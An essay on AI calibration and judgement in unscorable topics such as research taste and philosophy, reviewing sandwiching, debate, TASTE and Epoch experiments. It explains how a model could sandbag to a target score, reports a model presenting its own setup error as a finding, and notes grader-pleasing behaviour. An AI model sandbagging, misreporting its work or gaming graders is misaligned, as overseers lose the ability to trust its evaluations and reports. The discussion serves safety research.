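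Understated ability is harder to detect. In sandbagging, a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. If it also claims to be weak in that topic, its score will match its claim. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model must assess itself accurately to sandbag to a particular score. Suppose a model wants to get 60 of 100 questions right and believes it can answer all of them, but can really answer only 70. If it deliberately fails 40 at random, it will get about 42 right. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models are overconfident enough to miss their target by a margin evaluators would notice, but better self-assessment would remove this clue.

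Accurate self-assessment could also help a misused or misaligned system choose what to attempt. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed step may expose the attacker, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. The same ability makes a model safer in ordinary work, where it can decline a task before doing damage, and it is hard to see how training could produce only one of these effects. This is a reason for overseers to prefer keeping their own test records, which give them most of the benefit without training the model to predict its failures. However, a model that can read the records gains the same information.

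## Topics in which nobody can score the answers

Both kinds of calibration compare an estimate with the share of answers that turn out to be right. In contract law, an overseer can pay a lawyer to mark 20 answers and find that share. In some other topics, nobody can mark the answers when the overseer needs them marked.

Nobody can grade a twenty-year strategy until the twenty years have passed. Philosophers still disagree about questions they have studied for centuries, so they can't supply agreed answers to grade against. Research judgement has both problems, because experts disagree about which projects are worth doing and the results come only after the money is spent. A plan may also depend on more detail than any overseer can follow.

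Overseers most need a model's warnings in these topics, because they can't find its errors themselves. But these are also the topics where they have the least evidence about whether the warnings are accurate. They can get indirect evidence, but each method depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Experiments in which experts score the answers afterwards

Researchers can study a topic that experts can score, and keep the experts away until the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of the experts. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. With help from an unreliable chat assistant, participants answered MMLU questions and questions about stories they had no time to read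 in full. They did better than both the assistant alone and people without it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

These experiments assume that a non-expert supervising a model on a story resembles an expert supervising a more capable model on a question nobody has answered. One difference is that Khan's debaters could quote passages that the system had checked against the story, while a debate about ethics has no text to check quotes against. The experiments also need questions with known answers, so they can't include the disputes where overseers most need help.

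The research group Epoch AI has experts grade models' attempts at the group's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

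In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the reply length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't know how to run such an experiment could easily have believed it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. Epoch's scores measure the quality of the work, not how sure the models were of it.

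### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions can't be answered yet but will be later. Researchers can record a model's estimates and wait, or use past questions whose outcomes are now known. *TastyBench* (2025) uses past outcomes to test research taste, the ability to recognise promising research. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by citations gained per month in their first 15 months. A model then compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, producing a second ranking to check against the citation ranking.

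This test assumes that citations measure quality and that the model doesn't remember which papers became well known. The second assumption gets weaker with each new model, because its training text may include later discussion of the papers. The test also began with papers that already had at least 20 citations, so it leaves out failed projects, which a funder would most like to avoid.

Recording forecasts and waiting avoids the memory problem, but failures can be scored before successes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 safety methods an 80% chance of still working in five years. Twenty will fail, perhaps four a year. After the first year, only the four failures are settled. An evaluator who scored them would find 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, although nothing is wrong with the forecasts. The evaluator has to wait the full five years or ask about shorter periods.

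Testing forecasts over shorter periods helps only if a model that forecasts well over one year also does so over twenty. Major strategic decisions also produce few outcomes. An adviser who is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten decisions right, so a good record over ten decisions is weak evidence of good judgement.

### Agreement with experts as a substitute

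When outcomes are unavailable, researchers often compare a model's judgements with those of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research, much of which concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and again after discussing it with a partner. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

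The table shows the percentage of the time that one researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with the preferences of the researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of these experts' preferences were weak predictors of what their colleagues would prefer. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have made strong confidence more informative, although the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

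For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave them scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

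The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, and on the 52 pairs without them, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person's taste. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more effort. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer.

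### What agreement can and can't show about confidence

TASTE asked each model for a probability that one proposal had received the higher score. The models' published scores depend only on which proposal each model favoured, so they measure accuracy and not calibration. In the main version, the probability was about how a particular researcher would score the proposals, so a model could be well calibrated about researchers' opinions without being calibrated about which research will succeed.

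Scoring the probabilities against the labels would raise a further problem, because the labels can be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that labels and outside scores each identify it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q ≈ 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal would then agree with only 87% of the labels. A model that was right in 90% of the cases where it stated 90% confidence would agree with

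0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13 ≈ 0.79

of them, and would look 11 points overconfident while being perfectly calibrated.

The assumption of independent errors may well be wrong. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about future AI systems, they can agree and all be wrong, and a model without that belief would lose marks. Some disagreements may also have no correct label. When Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Future experiments could settle the first kind but not the second.

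Researchers can also test a model's probabilities for consistency without labels. If a model gives the first of two proposals an 80% chance of being preferred, it should still give that proposal 80% when their order is swapped. If it gives 55% instead, the two figures must be wrong by at least 12.5 points on average, whatever the right figure is. In TASTE, swapping the order changed Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities by 25 points on average and Fable 5's by four. Models whose probabilities changed less tended to agree with the labels more (r = −0.46 between the size of the change and accuracy).

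Measuring a model's consistency gives a minimum for its error but no maximum, since a model can be biased in the same direction every time. On the 18 pairs of proposals written in response to the same research question, Fable 5 agreed with only 31% of the labels. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's agreement on these pairs to 47%.

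### Whether good judgement carries over to unverifiable topics

A developer could instead measure a model's performance on topics with answer keys and assume it carries over to the rest. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends a version of this idea. People know many things they can't verify directly, such as that the universe is not five minutes old. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than philosophy, but it produced a general ability to reason that also works on philosophical questions. Training AI systems to reason well could have the same effect.

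The essay describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that makes the extrapolation explicit. Developers would train several highly capable systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as trusting intuitions more or preferring simpler theories. They would test which rules produced the best results in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the systems with those rules about philosophy.

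Choosing a system by its performance on verifiable questions, then relying on it for unverifiable ones, depends on a correlation between the two abilities that nobody can measure directly. Suppose ten systems differ in both abilities, each ability follows a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. The best of the ten on verifiable questions will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on those questions, and its expected advantage on unverifiable questions is about 1.5 × ρ standard deviations. The selection works well if ρ is 0.8, but if ρ is zero it is no better than a random choice, even though the developers would have more confidence in it.

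Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason why ρ might be low. In ethics, a system may need the right starting intuitions, and careful reasoning from the wrong ones could produce a consistent but false view. He replies that if success in other fields doesn't make a system good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that its philosophical answers are right.

One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter rejected this answer. If philosophy differs from the verifiable topics, people can adjust for the difference, for example by asking whether the rules a system follows are plausible in themselves. In reply, someone suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The first reader called this an improvement but pointed out that choosing those answers already requires a view about how to do philosophy.

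Another reader challenged the comparison with human knowledge. One of Bentham's Bulldog's examples is our belief that stars still exist after they move beyond the visible universe. According to the reader, we believe this because it follows from extensively tested physics, so the evidence is indirect but still empirical. This suggests that extrapolation is safest where a tested theory connects the verifiable cases to the unverifiable ones. The reader thinks ethics works the same way, but ethics has no theory that experts accept as they accept the physics of an expanding universe.

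A second plan in the essay does not need answer keys. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems reasoned better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him. A reader found this assumption far from obvious.

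The evidence from current models is against relying on their judgement on such topics. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a finding, and most models in TASTE could not pick out the proposals that experts preferred. Training against a grader can also teach a model to please the grader. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's opinion, but a chain of AI graders would be particularly vulnerable to such behaviour.

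Tests of research ability provide some evidence about whether performance on one kind of task carries over to another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the leading models on general agent tests but scored near chance on TASTE.

Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) mention analyses in which AI exceeded a human expert baseline at directing its own research. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matters for delegation because, as frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, people can hand over tasks with a numerical score but must still decide which scores are worth improving.

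A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them, so low agreement alone doesn't prove poor taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same fields went on to write, and found a poor match. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. If the models had spotted good opportunities that people had missed, those proposals should have been rated higher. But the reviewers were predicting success, and they may share their field's blind spots.

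A model's confidence may be inaccurate on these topics even if its competence carries over. Trained confidence tends to stay accurate only near the training topics, and elsewhere it depends on how consistently the model answers. A model that gives the same answer to a moral question every time would report high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Developers can estimate the size of this problem by treating a scorable topic as if it had no answer key, predicting the model's calibration there from other topics, and then checking the prediction against the key. This method will underestimate the problem if topics with answer keys resemble one another more than they resemble philosophy.

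### Humility without an accuracy figure

A model should give different warnings for a topic where it is unreliable and a topic where its answers have never been scored. Suppose a model has answered 100 two-option questions about tax and got 50 right. It has also ranked many research proposals, but nobody has scored its choices. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the best single estimate of its accuracy is 50% in both topics.

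Suppose an expert marks ten new answers in each topic and all are right. The estimate for tax rises from 50% to only about 54%, while the estimate for research proposals rises from 50% to 92%. If the model reported only "50%" for both topics, users couldn't tell these cases apart. Users who know that the model gets half of its tax answers wrong have a reason to give the work to someone else. If they know instead that nobody has checked its answers about research proposals, they have a reason to look for an expert, start recording outcomes, or make a decision that can be reversed later.

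A model can give a probability for a claim and also say that nobody can score answers on its topic. This answers the objection that a rational agent can give a probability for anything, so calling a topic unscored is an evasion. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, gives "maybe 60%" odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The figure reflects how he weighs the arguments, but he has no record of how often such claims come true when he gives them 60%. A model should likewise give its probability and say that nobody has tested it.

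A model can also separate the parts of its answer that somebody could check from the rest. When recommending a research proposal, it might give a 70% chance that safety researchers would prefer it, cite the earlier experiments it relies on, and say that it has no results on whether such projects succeed. The overseer can then ask researchers which proposal they prefer and look up the experiments. In a philosophical argument, the model can say which premise it is least sure of and whether its conclusion would change without that premise, so that a reader who rejects the premise knows whether to reject the conclusion too.

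Even when nobody can score the answers, a model should take the available evidence into account. For example, a model asked to choose between safety proposals should mention that models have agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance. The experts may be wrong, but this is still more informative than saying that nobody can know.

Training models to make such statements is risky in topics where answers can't be checked against outcomes, because a grader can reward only how humble a reply sounds. If a model says "I may well be wrong about this" after every philosophical answer, no later result will show that it used the phrase indiscriminately. Developers could instead train the behaviour in topics with hidden answer keys, where a model loses marks if it treats its strong and weak topics alike, and use consistency tests to look for obvious failures elsewhere.
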